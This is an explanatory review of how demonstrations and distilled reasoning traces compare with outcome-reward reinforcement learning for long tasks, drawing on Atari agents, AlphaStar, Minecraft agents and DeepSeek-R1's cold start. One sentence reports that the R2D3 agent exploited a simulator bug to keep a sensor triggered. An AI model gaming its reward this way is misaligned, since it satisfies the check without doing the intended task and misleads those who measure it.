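# Imitation of demonstrations and distilled reasoning traces as a substitute for learning long-horizon credit from outcomes

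## Long-horizon credit and what a demonstration supplies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes what changes, and occasionally receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. In imitation learning, the agent instead trains to copy recordings of someone who can already do the task. The two methods differ most on long tasks, where an agent may make hundreds or thousands of decisions before it receives any reward. A reinforcement learning agent then has to work out which of those decisions mattered. Imitation seems to avoid this problem, but researchers disagree about how far it does.

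An agent's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. One attempt at a task produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of observations and actions, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions between the start and the end or the reward. An *outcome reward* is a single score at the end of the attempt, such as 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of a human or a stronger agent doing the task. The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning, without any reward, to train the network to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state.

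### Exploration, credit and execution

At least three things make long tasks hard, and they are easy to confuse because in each case an observer sees only that the agent fails.

An agent that has to pick up a key, carry it across a building and open a door to reach a reward faces two problems. It first has to stumble on a success, which is the problem of *exploration*. It then has to work out that picking up the key mattered and that circling the hallway twice did not, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define credit assignment as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from experience. They acknowledge that experimenters often struggle to tell the two problems apart, and that nobody knows what share of successes a credit method needs in its data before it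 starts to work. Common algorithms often fail to extract a reliable signal from a handful of isolated successes, so an agent can reach the reward without learning how to reach it again.

*Execution* means carrying out a known plan without making mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its integer and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning before answering helped enormously, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. The numbers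 will have changed since these 2025 models, but the experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it knows how to do every step.

If each step succeeds with a constant probability p and the agent never repairs an error, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has even odds of finishing about 69 steps; at 99.9%, about 693. Assuming constant accuracy is optimistic, since Sinha and colleagues also found that models without intermediate reasoning made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the context.

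### A corridor with 20 choices

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and chooses left or right 20 times. It always reaches the far end, where it receives a reward of 1 if all 20 choices match one fixed sequence and 0 otherwise.

Similar toy problems appear in earlier work. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock", and *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses a "blind cliff walk". In both, a wrong action ends the attempt immediately, so the agent could in principle tell where it went wrong. The corridor removes that clue. Its correct choices must also follow no pattern. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that the usual version of such a chain has the same correct action at every step, so a neural network soon predicts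 that action everywhere and solves the whole chain at once.

Random play gets all 20 choices right once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts on average. With 30 choices, the average rises to more than a billion attempts. Each failed attempt at the 20-choice task provides only about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information, because it rules out just one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. A failed attempt earns 0 whether it gets three choices right or 19.

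Reinforcement learning algorithms often measure credit by the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before choosing it. For an agent that plays at random, a correct first choice raises the chance of success from 1/2²⁰ to 1/2¹⁹, an advantage of less than one millionth. A correct last choice after 19 correct ones has an advantage of one half, but the agent reaches that point only once in 524,288 attempts on average.

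One demonstration labels all 20 choices, and an agent that clones it perfectly succeeds every time. A corridor with 40 choices needs a demonstration only twice as long, while random play would need about a trillion attempts. The execution problem remains, though. An agent that reproduces each choice with 95% reliability gets through all 20 only 36% of the time.

The demonstration also omits the reason for each choice. Suppose a mark on the wall had shown the correct side each time. An agent that memorised 20 positions and an agent that learned to read the marks would reproduce the recording equally well, but only the second could find its way through a new corridor.

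The recording also doesn't show which choices matter. If only the seventh and fifteenth choices in the corridor affected the reward, random play would succeed one time in four and exploration would no longer be a problem, but the demonstration would still show 20 choices with nothing to distinguish them. Pignatelli and colleagues make the general point with an example in which the first action alone decides the result and every later action is "optimal" only because nothing can go wrong any more. An agent can behave well once it has found one optimal trajectory, but it needs more than that to know the credit of each action. This gap is harmless if the agent copies perfectly, but an imperfect copier spends as much effort on the 18 choices that don't affect the reward as on the two that do.

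An agent with access to the corridor could fill this gap by replaying the demonstration 20 times, flipping one choice each time, and seeing which flips lose the reward. This works as long as no choice can stand in for another. Twenty attempts is far fewer than a million, but the agent still needs their outcomes, which the recording alone does not supply.

Finally, a demonstration omits what to do after a mistake. If each distinct history counts as a separate situation, an agent in the corridor could face 1,048,575 situations in which it has to choose, and the demonstration passes through 20 of them. Even if the corridor allowed the agent to walk back and correct an error, a flawless demonstration would never show it doing so. This omission leads to *compounding error*, in which a slip takes the agent into unfamiliar states where further slips are more likely.

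Some teachers can supply more than a recording of their actions. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) consider an expert that gives the learner the total future cost of each available action. A large difference between the cost of "left" and the cost of "right" means that the choice matters, so the expert provides credit as well as labels. The learner can consult it in any state during training, including states reached through the learner's own errors, so it also teaches recovery. Sun and colleagues construct a task on which imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement learning algorithm. However, their theory assumes access to the costs, which a recording alone does not include.

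An agent can also use a demonstration without copying its actions. Salimans and Chen start the agent's attempts near the end of the demonstration and move the starting point backwards as the agent learns, so it only has to discover a short stretch at a time. On the cliff walk, this cut the training time from exponential in the number of steps to quadratic. The demonstration solves the exploration problem, but the agent still learns from the reward.

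### How language models learn from outcomes and from copies

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its trajectory is the full output. The output often includes a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate thinking that the model writes before its final answer. When the model works as an agent, calling tools or browsing the web, the trajectory spans many turns, and an action can be a whole response.

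*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports trajectories of about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agent trajectories routinely run for 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, with one reward at the end.

In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, computes a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, the correct answers get a weight of about +1.73, and the wrong ones get about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer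 less likely, in proportion to that weight. If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as in the corridor example.

Learning from outcomes gives every token in an answer the same weight. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of correct ones, and all of them receive the same penalty. Helpful steps are separated from the rest only over many attempts. A step that helps appears more often in good answers than in bad ones, so it becomes more likely, while a habit that appears equally often in both stays, on average, as likely as before. This works, but it is slow and noisy, and the noise gets worse as answers get longer.

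Researchers keep developing new methods to improve credit assignment. Zhang counts 56 core methods between January 2024 and July 2026. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, according to how improbable the response at each step was under the model. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its work as it goes and cites certain turns as critical. The method then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts and gives some of them extra weight. Both papers start from the claim that a sparse outcome reward carries very little information about a long trajectory, and both report better results than the methods they compare against.

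*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained language model. It trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability of each next token in the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write SFT and reinforcement learning as the same update with two settings, who produced the text and how much weight each token gets. In SFT, the text comes from someone other than the model (*off-policy* data) rather than from the model itself (*on-policy* data), and every token has a weight of 1. SFT has no failed attempts to subtract, so a demonstrator's pointless habits never average out and the model learns them too.

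Both kinds of training need a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For policies P and Q choosing among actions a in the same state,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ).

The KL divergence between teacher and student is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate, but it depends on the direction in which it is measured. If a teacher goes left with probability 0.9 and a student with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 from teacher to student (with natural logarithms) and about 0.51 from student to teacher. Maximising the likelihood of demonstrated text amounts to minimising the divergence from teacher to student. This averages over what the teacher does, so it penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher does. The divergence from student to teacher averages over what the student does, so it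 penalises actions the teacher would hardly ever take. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of this second kind, with the model's own starting checkpoint in the teacher's place. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write that this penalty is mainly for stability, because it keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

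### Four views on copying

Given all this, there are roughly four positions on what copying can do for an agent that has to learn a long task.

- Copying is a starting point: a short round of it brings the learner to where it sometimes succeeds, and outcome rewards take over from there.
- Copying is enough for the learner: with good enough demonstrations or reasoning traces, the student reaches the skill without any outcome training of its own.
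- Copying passes on credit that a teacher has already learned: the teacher paid for the trial and error, and its choices or probabilities carry the result over to the student (*distillation*).
- A learner can copy its own successes: it generates many attempts, keeps the ones that worked and trains on those by imitation.

These views are not mutually exclusive, and a single training pipeline can draw on several. Experiments can at least partly settle their disagreements. If copying errors grow quickly with task length, the second view is hard to defend for long tasks, and the third needs a teacher who can respond to the student's own mistakes. The first view depends on whether outcome training adds solutions that copying could not have supplied, or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. The second and third depend on whether a student learns the reasoning in a trace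 or little more than its form. It is also unclear whether results from single-answer mathematics hold for agents that act over many steps, and whether a student that copies a teacher's skills also picks up the teacher's aims.

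## Human demonstrations in hard-exploration games

The view that an agent should get its start from copying and learn the rest from outcomes came largely from work on video games. A game's score is a ready-made reward, but in a few games points came so rarely that agents learning by trial and error made almost no progress. Most of the scores below are now out of date, and agents that never saw a human play have beaten many of them. The experiments are still useful because several of the researchers also ran their agents without the demonstrations or without the reinforcement learning, which showed how much each part contributed.

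### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated early agents

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, an explorer moves through underground rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. An agent that presses buttons at random has to complete every stage by luck, and the probabilities of the separate stages multiply. Salimans and Chen estimate that such an agent gets about one reward in half a million steps.

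That isn't an impossible wait. An agent that played at random for 200 million steps would pick up the key about 400 times. But it would then have to learn from those isolated successes, and many agents of the time did this by *Q-learning*, which carries credit backwards slowly. The network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves that estimate towards

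r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the value of the best action in the next state s′. The *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. When the agent grabs the key, only the value of its last move rises at first. The move before that gains value in a later update, and so on back to the first ladder.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) points out that several hundred steps can separate one reward from the next in this game. With the usual discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is weighted at 0.7% of its original size, so almost no learning signal reaches the earlier actions.

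Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that standard agents scored 2,500 points or below in Montezuma's Revenge, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play. An average human scores about 4,750. Agents did even worse in Pitfall, which has few rewards and many small penalties, and learned to do effectively nothing.

### Demonstrations kept in the replay memory

A Q-learning agent of this kind stores its past steps in a *replay memory* and trains on samples from it. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) added human play to the same memory and never deleted it. For Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's agent, DQfD, had five human games totaling 17,949 steps, including the rewards the human had earned, so it had examples of collecting the key before it made its first move.

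Adding the recordings wasn't enough by itself. A demonstration shows one action per state, and the network's values for all the other actions are arbitrary. Because the update takes a maximum over actions, one inflated guess can spread to every state that leads to it. Hester and colleagues therefore added a *margin loss*,

maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a*),

where a* is the human's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the network values the human's action at 5. If the best alternative stands at 4.5, the loss is 4.5 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.3, and training pushes the two apart. If the alternative stands at 4, the loss is zero. The margin makes the agent prefer what the human did and brings the untried actions down to sensible values.

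DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. Each update combines the margin loss with ordinary Q-learning, a ten-step version of Q-learning that carries credit back faster, and a penalty on large network weights. DQfD then starts to play and trains on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience, applying the margin loss only to the demonstrations.

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a similar agent that had no demonstrations and with a network that only copied. The average scores on five of their 42 games were:

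| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Rewards only | Copying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Breakout | 79 | 308 | 275 | 3.5 |

On Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, the agent needed both demonstrations and outcome training. Copying alone stayed below the best demonstration in all 42 games, and in most of them the network couldn't reproduce the human's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. But copying beat DQfD in three games, including Private Eye and Pitfall, where rewards are very hard to find. Outcome training added nothing there, at least with this algorithm.

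The demonstrations solved exploration up to the point the recorded human had reached. Q-learning still had to assign credit, but it had complete successful sequences to learn from. DQfD still played poorly, reaching only 13% of the human's best score on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent continued to use the demonstrations during training. It chose its training samples partly by how wrong its predictions on them were, and on the hardest games the share of human data grew as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the recordings became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

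Pohlen and colleagues' agent, Ape-X DQfD, raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge to 29,384 with the same five human games and was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the first level. It ran 128 copies of the game in parallel and drew exactly a quarter of every training batch from the human data. Its discount factor γ was 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away kept 61% of its value.

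Such a high γ normally makes Q-learning unstable. Neighbouring states then have almost the same value, so when training raises the estimate for one state, the network tends to raise the estimate for the next state too. The target for the first estimate is computed from the second, so both can keep rising and diverge. Pohlen and colleagues added a *temporal consistency loss*, which penalises any change in the estimate for the next state. Without it, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance then collapsed. The agent could therefore assign credit over a longer horizon because of a change to the learning algorithm, which the demonstrations could not have provided.

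"Observe and Look Further" also reports two ablations of Ape-X DQfD on six games. Removing the demonstrations sharply lowered scores on the sparse-reward games. Keeping the demonstrations in memory but removing the margin loss, which pushes the agent to choose the human's actions, changed little. The agent apparently benefited much more from seeing the rewarded steps than from being pushed to imitate the human. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because Ape-X DQfD applied the margin loss only to the single best human episode, so there was less of it to remove.

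Human data could also hurt performance. In Seaquest, where random play finds rewards easily, Ape-X DQfD scored 13,604, while an earlier agent of the same family without demonstrations scored 392,952. The earlier agent ran more parallel copies, but imitating the human probably explains part of a gap this large. A deeper network recovered most of the difference.

Atari games begin in almost the same state every time, which makes a recorded demonstration unusually easy to follow. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight three-dimensional tasks in which colours, shapes and positions changed with every attempt. In one of them, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a plinth, pick up the ball, touch it to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to a large apple, which is the only reward. Human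 demonstrations of this task lasted about 490 frames.

The R2D3 agent had 100 human demonstrations per task and a network with memory of earlier observations in the same attempt. It trained by Q-learning on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience. It learned six of the eight tasks and beat the average human demonstrator on four. Behaviour cloning and DQfD learned none. R2D3, DQfD and a version of R2D3 without demonstrations each played for at least 10 billion steps, and the version without demonstrations never received a positive reward.

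Training worked best with very little human data. On four of the six tasks, the best share was 1 in 256, the lowest that Gulcehre and colleagues tried, or about one human sequence in every eight batches. They also compared how the agents behaved before learning to succeed at a task that required pushing a block onto a sensor. The agent without demonstrations moved around the room at random, while R2D3 spent its time near the blocks and pushed them about, billions of steps before rewards began to drive its learning. This is good evidence that the demonstrations worked by steering exploration, and that the agent learned for itself which pushes mattered.

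Outcome training then led R2D3 to behavior the humans had not demonstrated. One task required stacking two objects so that one stayed in contact with a sensor. R2D3 learned to exploit a bug that kept the sensor active when the agent pressed the object against it in a precise way.

### Starting states moved backwards from the goal

Salimans and Chen had made the cliff walk easy by moving the starting point backward, and they used the same method on Montezuma's Revenge with a single human game of about 15 minutes. Although they were novice players, they scored 71,500 points in that game because their recording tool let them rewind and undo mistakes.

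From each starting point, the agent plays on and learns from the game score using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Once at least 20% of attempts match or beat the human's score over the same stretch, the starting point moves slightly earlier. Training ends when the starting point reaches the beginning of the game. The recording supplies only starting states, scores to match, and a few moves to replay before each start to give the network some recent history.

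The trained agent scored 74,500. It picked up diamonds that the human had left behind, and once waited for a key to reappear, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known was possible. They did not run the same agent on the full game without the demonstration. However, earlier researchers had also started agents from demonstration states without moving the starting point backwards, and Salimans and Chen found that they had to move it gradually to get any benefit.

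Using a demonstration this way removes nearly all of the exploration problem and also makes credit assignment easier. The agent can already finish the game from a slightly later point, so a change in its score most likely comes from the few new moves at the start.

The agent was weakest at execution. Its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat the previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame. Human players also do worse under such conditions, though Salimans and Chen had the impression that humans lose less. The method also needs a game that can return to any saved state. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, which is about 26 years of play at normal speed. The researchers could not get the method to work on Pitfall or Gravitar.

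### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

The methods described so far need recordings from the agent's own copy of the game. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) used ordinary videos of people playing, which don't show which buttons the player pressed or give the rewards in a form the agent can read. The videos also differ from the agent's screen in size and colour, and some have text on top.

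The researchers first trained a network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, that captures what is happening in the game regardless of how the video looks. They gave the network two frames from the same video and had it predict how far apart in time they were. They also trained it to match frames to snippets of the soundtrack, because the game makes a noise when the player jumps or picks something up. Three videos per game were enough.

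They then took a single video and placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame. While the agent plays, it receives

0.5 if φ(agent's screen) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where φ is the embedding, centred and scaled to length 1, so that the product measures how similar the two screens are. The agent has to collect the checkpoints roughly in order, and only the next two count at any time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

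Trained on checkpoint rewards without the game score, the agent averaged 37,233 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 54,912 on Pitfall. Adding the game score raised these results to 58,175 and 76,813. Without the video, the same algorithm collected no reward in either game. The agent also made no progress in these two games when the researchers compared raw pixels instead of the embedding.

Because the next reward was always close by, the checkpoints solved exploration and removed most of the long-range credit problem. An action that led to the next checkpoint earned its reward soon afterward, so credit didn't have to pass back over hundreds of steps. The agent still had to learn which buttons to press and how to time its jumps, because a video contains no actions to copy. The method depends on the world looking much the same each time. Gulcehre and colleagues note that following a recording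 this closely can be extremely efficient when the starting conditions are fixed, but one video can't cover a room that is rearranged at every attempt.

### A cloned policy as the starting point

With enough recordings, behaviour cloning can produce a policy good enough for reinforcement learning to start from directly. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a top professional in 2016, first trained on 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. It had well over a thousand times as much human data as DQfD had for Montezuma's Revenge, which may be why cloning worked so much better in Go.

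Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did the same for a strategy game in which a match takes thousands of decisions. Their agent, AlphaStar, was first trained to clone the play in 971,000 recorded human games, using the usual cloning loss, the KL divergence from the human's choices to the agent's. The cloned agent ranked above 84% of human players. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, with winning as the main reward, and ended above 99.8% of human players. Throughout this stage, it was penalized for drifting away from the cloned policy. Agents trained without human data finished far weaker.

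In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft policy by cloning play from online videos, which don't record the players' actions. To recover the actions, they paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a model on these recordings to infer the player's action from the frames before and after it, then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of video. The policy cloned from these labels could chop down trees and make a crafting table. After further cloning on videos of the early game, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. This takes a skilled human about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. A randomly initialised network trained by reinforcement learning earned almost no reward and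 never learned to collect wood reliably.

In both cases the recordings removed the exploration problem by bringing the agent to a point where it sometimes succeeded. They also solved much of the execution problem, because the cloned policy could already carry out the basic skills. Reinforcement learning still had to assign credit for the final result. Baker and colleagues also penalised drift from the cloned policy, since an agent can forget a useful skill before it reaches the stage where it needs it. *Kickstarting* similarly penalises differences from another trained agent. Language-model developers call a short round of cloning before reinforcement learning a *cold start*.

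### Agents that used no human play

One objection is that demonstrations only made up for poor exploration and better exploration makes them unnecessary. This turned out to be largely right for the games themselves.

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to fix two problems that they believed had made earlier agents fail. Many of those agents received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Such an agent may explore half of one region, wander into another, and never return to the first, because the states along the way back are no longer new and bring little extra reward. Even when it tries to return, its random exploratory actions tend to throw it off course.

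Go-Explore keeps an archive of every distinct situation it has reached and how it got there. Two screens count as the same situation if they look alike after the algorithm shrinks them to 11 by 8 grey pixels. The algorithm repeatedly picks a situation, restores the game to that moment, takes up to 100 random actions and adds anything new to the archive. This first phase uses no neural network. In 57 of 100 runs, it finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 1.2 billion frames. Those runs took an average of about 11 hours to finish it on one 22-core machine.

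Go-Explore's first phase produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically each time. In a second phase, the researchers trained a policy to handle random disturbances by applying Salimans and Chen's backward method to Go-Explore's own trajectories instead of a human's. This worked 40% of the time with a single trajectory and in all five attempts with ten. The final policies averaged 43,763 points under random disturbances, compared with 34,900 for the human expert. The average rose to 666,474 when the researchers also recorded the explorer's position, room, level and keys in the archive.

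Go-Explore replaced human demonstrations with ones it found by search, then learned from them much as earlier agents had learned from people. This required a simulator that could return to any saved state and run without randomness during training. *First return, then explore* (2020) largely removed this requirement by training a policy to return to a chosen situation. The resulting agent still beat both earlier agents and humans on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall when it used the more detailed, game-specific archive.

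*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trained a family of policies without an archive or saved states. The policies ranged from very exploratory, with large bonuses for unfamiliar states, to purely score-seeking, and each had its own discount factor. A separate component learned which policy to use at each point in training. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, but it took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. Demonstrations didn't always save experience either, since Salimans and Chen used 50 billion frames.

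The Minecraft result is harder to compare. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a model that predicts what will happen next and practises inside those predictions. It was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, and it did so on a single graphics processor within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. But it played an easier version of the game than the one Baker and colleagues used. Blocks broke faster, and DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while the Video PreTraining agent had to drag things around an inventory with a mouse. Both agents also earned rewards for intermediate items on the way to the diamond, so the rewards included some human knowledge of the route.

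In these cases, a very large amount of simulated experience replaced human play, sometimes with the ability to return the simulator to an earlier state. Hester and colleagues built DQfD with other settings in mind, such as running a data centre, where there are logs of past operation but no accurate simulator, and where mistakes have serious consequences. Over the first million steps, DQfD performed better than its counterpart without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. The counterpart took 83 million steps on average to catch up, which may be more than an agent learning on real equipment ever gets.

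## Cold-start fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Like the researchers behind AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent, many developers of reasoning models use imitation before reinforcement learning. They begin with a cold start, which is fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek trained one model this way and another without the fine-tuning, both from the same base model, so comparing the two can help show what the imitation added.

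### R1-Zero and R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe both models in *DeepSeek-R1*. The base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters and had only learned to predict text. They made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to this base without SFT, an approach called *zero-RL*. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers.

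R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although it was not directly rewarded for either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

To make R1, the researchers started again from V3-Base and trained in four stages:

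1. SFT on a few thousand cold-start traces produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. The researchers sampled several answers per question from Dev2 and kept the correct ones (*rejection sampling*). SFT on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks produced Dev3.
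4. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. It lasted 1,700 steps, and the last 400 also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless.

The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that most of the cold-start traces came from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled its answers, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a conversational style. The supplement also reports that the SFT in stage 3 started again from V3-Base, which discarded the weights that reinforcement learning had produced in stage 2. Dev3 therefore learned from that reinforcement learning only by imitating text that Dev2 had generated.

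The scores, in percent, were as follows. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

| Checkpoint | Latest training | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 17.09 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 71.7 | 59.0 | 23.21 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 30.36 |
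| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 33.16 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 79.8 | 34.44 |

LiveCodeBench scores on hard problems rise at every row of the table, beginning with a gain from 17.09 for R1-Zero to 23.21 for Dev1. Dev1 is a separate model, not a later stage of R1-Zero's run, and it learned from R1-Zero's best answers after people had cleaned them up. Copying alone doesn't explain the gain, because Dev1 couldn't have achieved it without R1-Zero's millions of attempts. Part of the gain may also come from formatting, because the benchmark only runs code in a properly marked block.

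The cold start looks worse in mathematics. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of cold-start traces. Still, the base model began at 15.6%, so a few thousand traces were enough to recover about 70% of R1-Zero's gain.

From Dev1 onwards, the two rounds of reinforcement learning added 8.4 points on hard programming problems, and the second round of SFT added 2.8. That SFT round trained Dev3 from the base model rather than from Dev2's weights, and Dev3 still scored slightly higher than the model whose answers it copied.

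The table can't show how well R1 would have performed without its cold start, because that would require a run with the same later stages and no cold-start traces. R1-Zero had no cold start, but it also had no language reward and no later stages, and for the last part of its training it could write answers twice as long as R1 could in its first round. R1-Zero still scored higher than the finished R1 on some tests, with 88.1% against 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 75.8% against 71.5% on graduate-level science questions.

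### Readability and the first success

DeepSeek added the cold start mainly to make the model pleasant to use, and the jump in its IF-Eval score shows that this worked. R1 reasons in the first person and in the user's language. Guo and colleagues warn that users may trust this style too much, since it reflects DeepSeek's design choices and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence.

A cold start can also determine whether reinforcement learning begins to improve the model, because GRPO learns from a question only when the sampled answers include both successes and failures. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 answers is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 1.6% when p is 0.1% and 56% when p is 5%. A little imitation that raised p from 0.1% to 5% would make about 35 times as many questions useful for training, even though 95% of the model's answers would still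 fail.

R1-Zero didn't need cold-start fine-tuning because V3-Base could already answer enough questions correctly. If every training question had been as easy for it as the average AIME question, about 93% of the groups of sampled answers would have contained a correct one from the start. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no progress on AIME. In *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025), which trains a model to recommend products, reinforcement learning without prior SFT started from a lower reward and stayed below the run with SFT.

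Agents that use tools often need to get the format right to succeed. In *Search More, Think Less*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2026) trained a web-search agent with outcome rewards and ended an attempt with a reward of 0 as soon as the agent wrote a malformed tool call. Even occasional formatting errors would therefore leave most long searches with no reward. Before this reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the agent on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.

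### How too much copying hurts

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that more imitation before reinforcement learning is not always better, and that it can be a mistake to start from the SFT checkpoint that scored best, as developers have often done.

SFT makes a model's attempts more alike, which can make the model harder to improve with GRPO. Researchers usually measure how varied the attempts are by the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as probability spreads over more alternatives. Two models can both succeed on 20% of their attempts and yet differ in whether GRPO can improve them, because GRPO requires groups of answers that contain both successes and failures. If one model solves every question one time in five, 83% of its groups of eight answers contain both. If the other always solves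 the same fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, none of its groups do.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) varied only the amount of SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on reasoning traces for 5,000 programming problems, for 1 to 5.8 passes (*epochs*) through the data. They then trained every checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Before reinforcement learning, more SFT raised single-attempt accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the order reversed during reinforcement learning. The model with one epoch of SFT peaked at 80.6% on pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, while the model with 5.8 epochs peaked at 48.1%.

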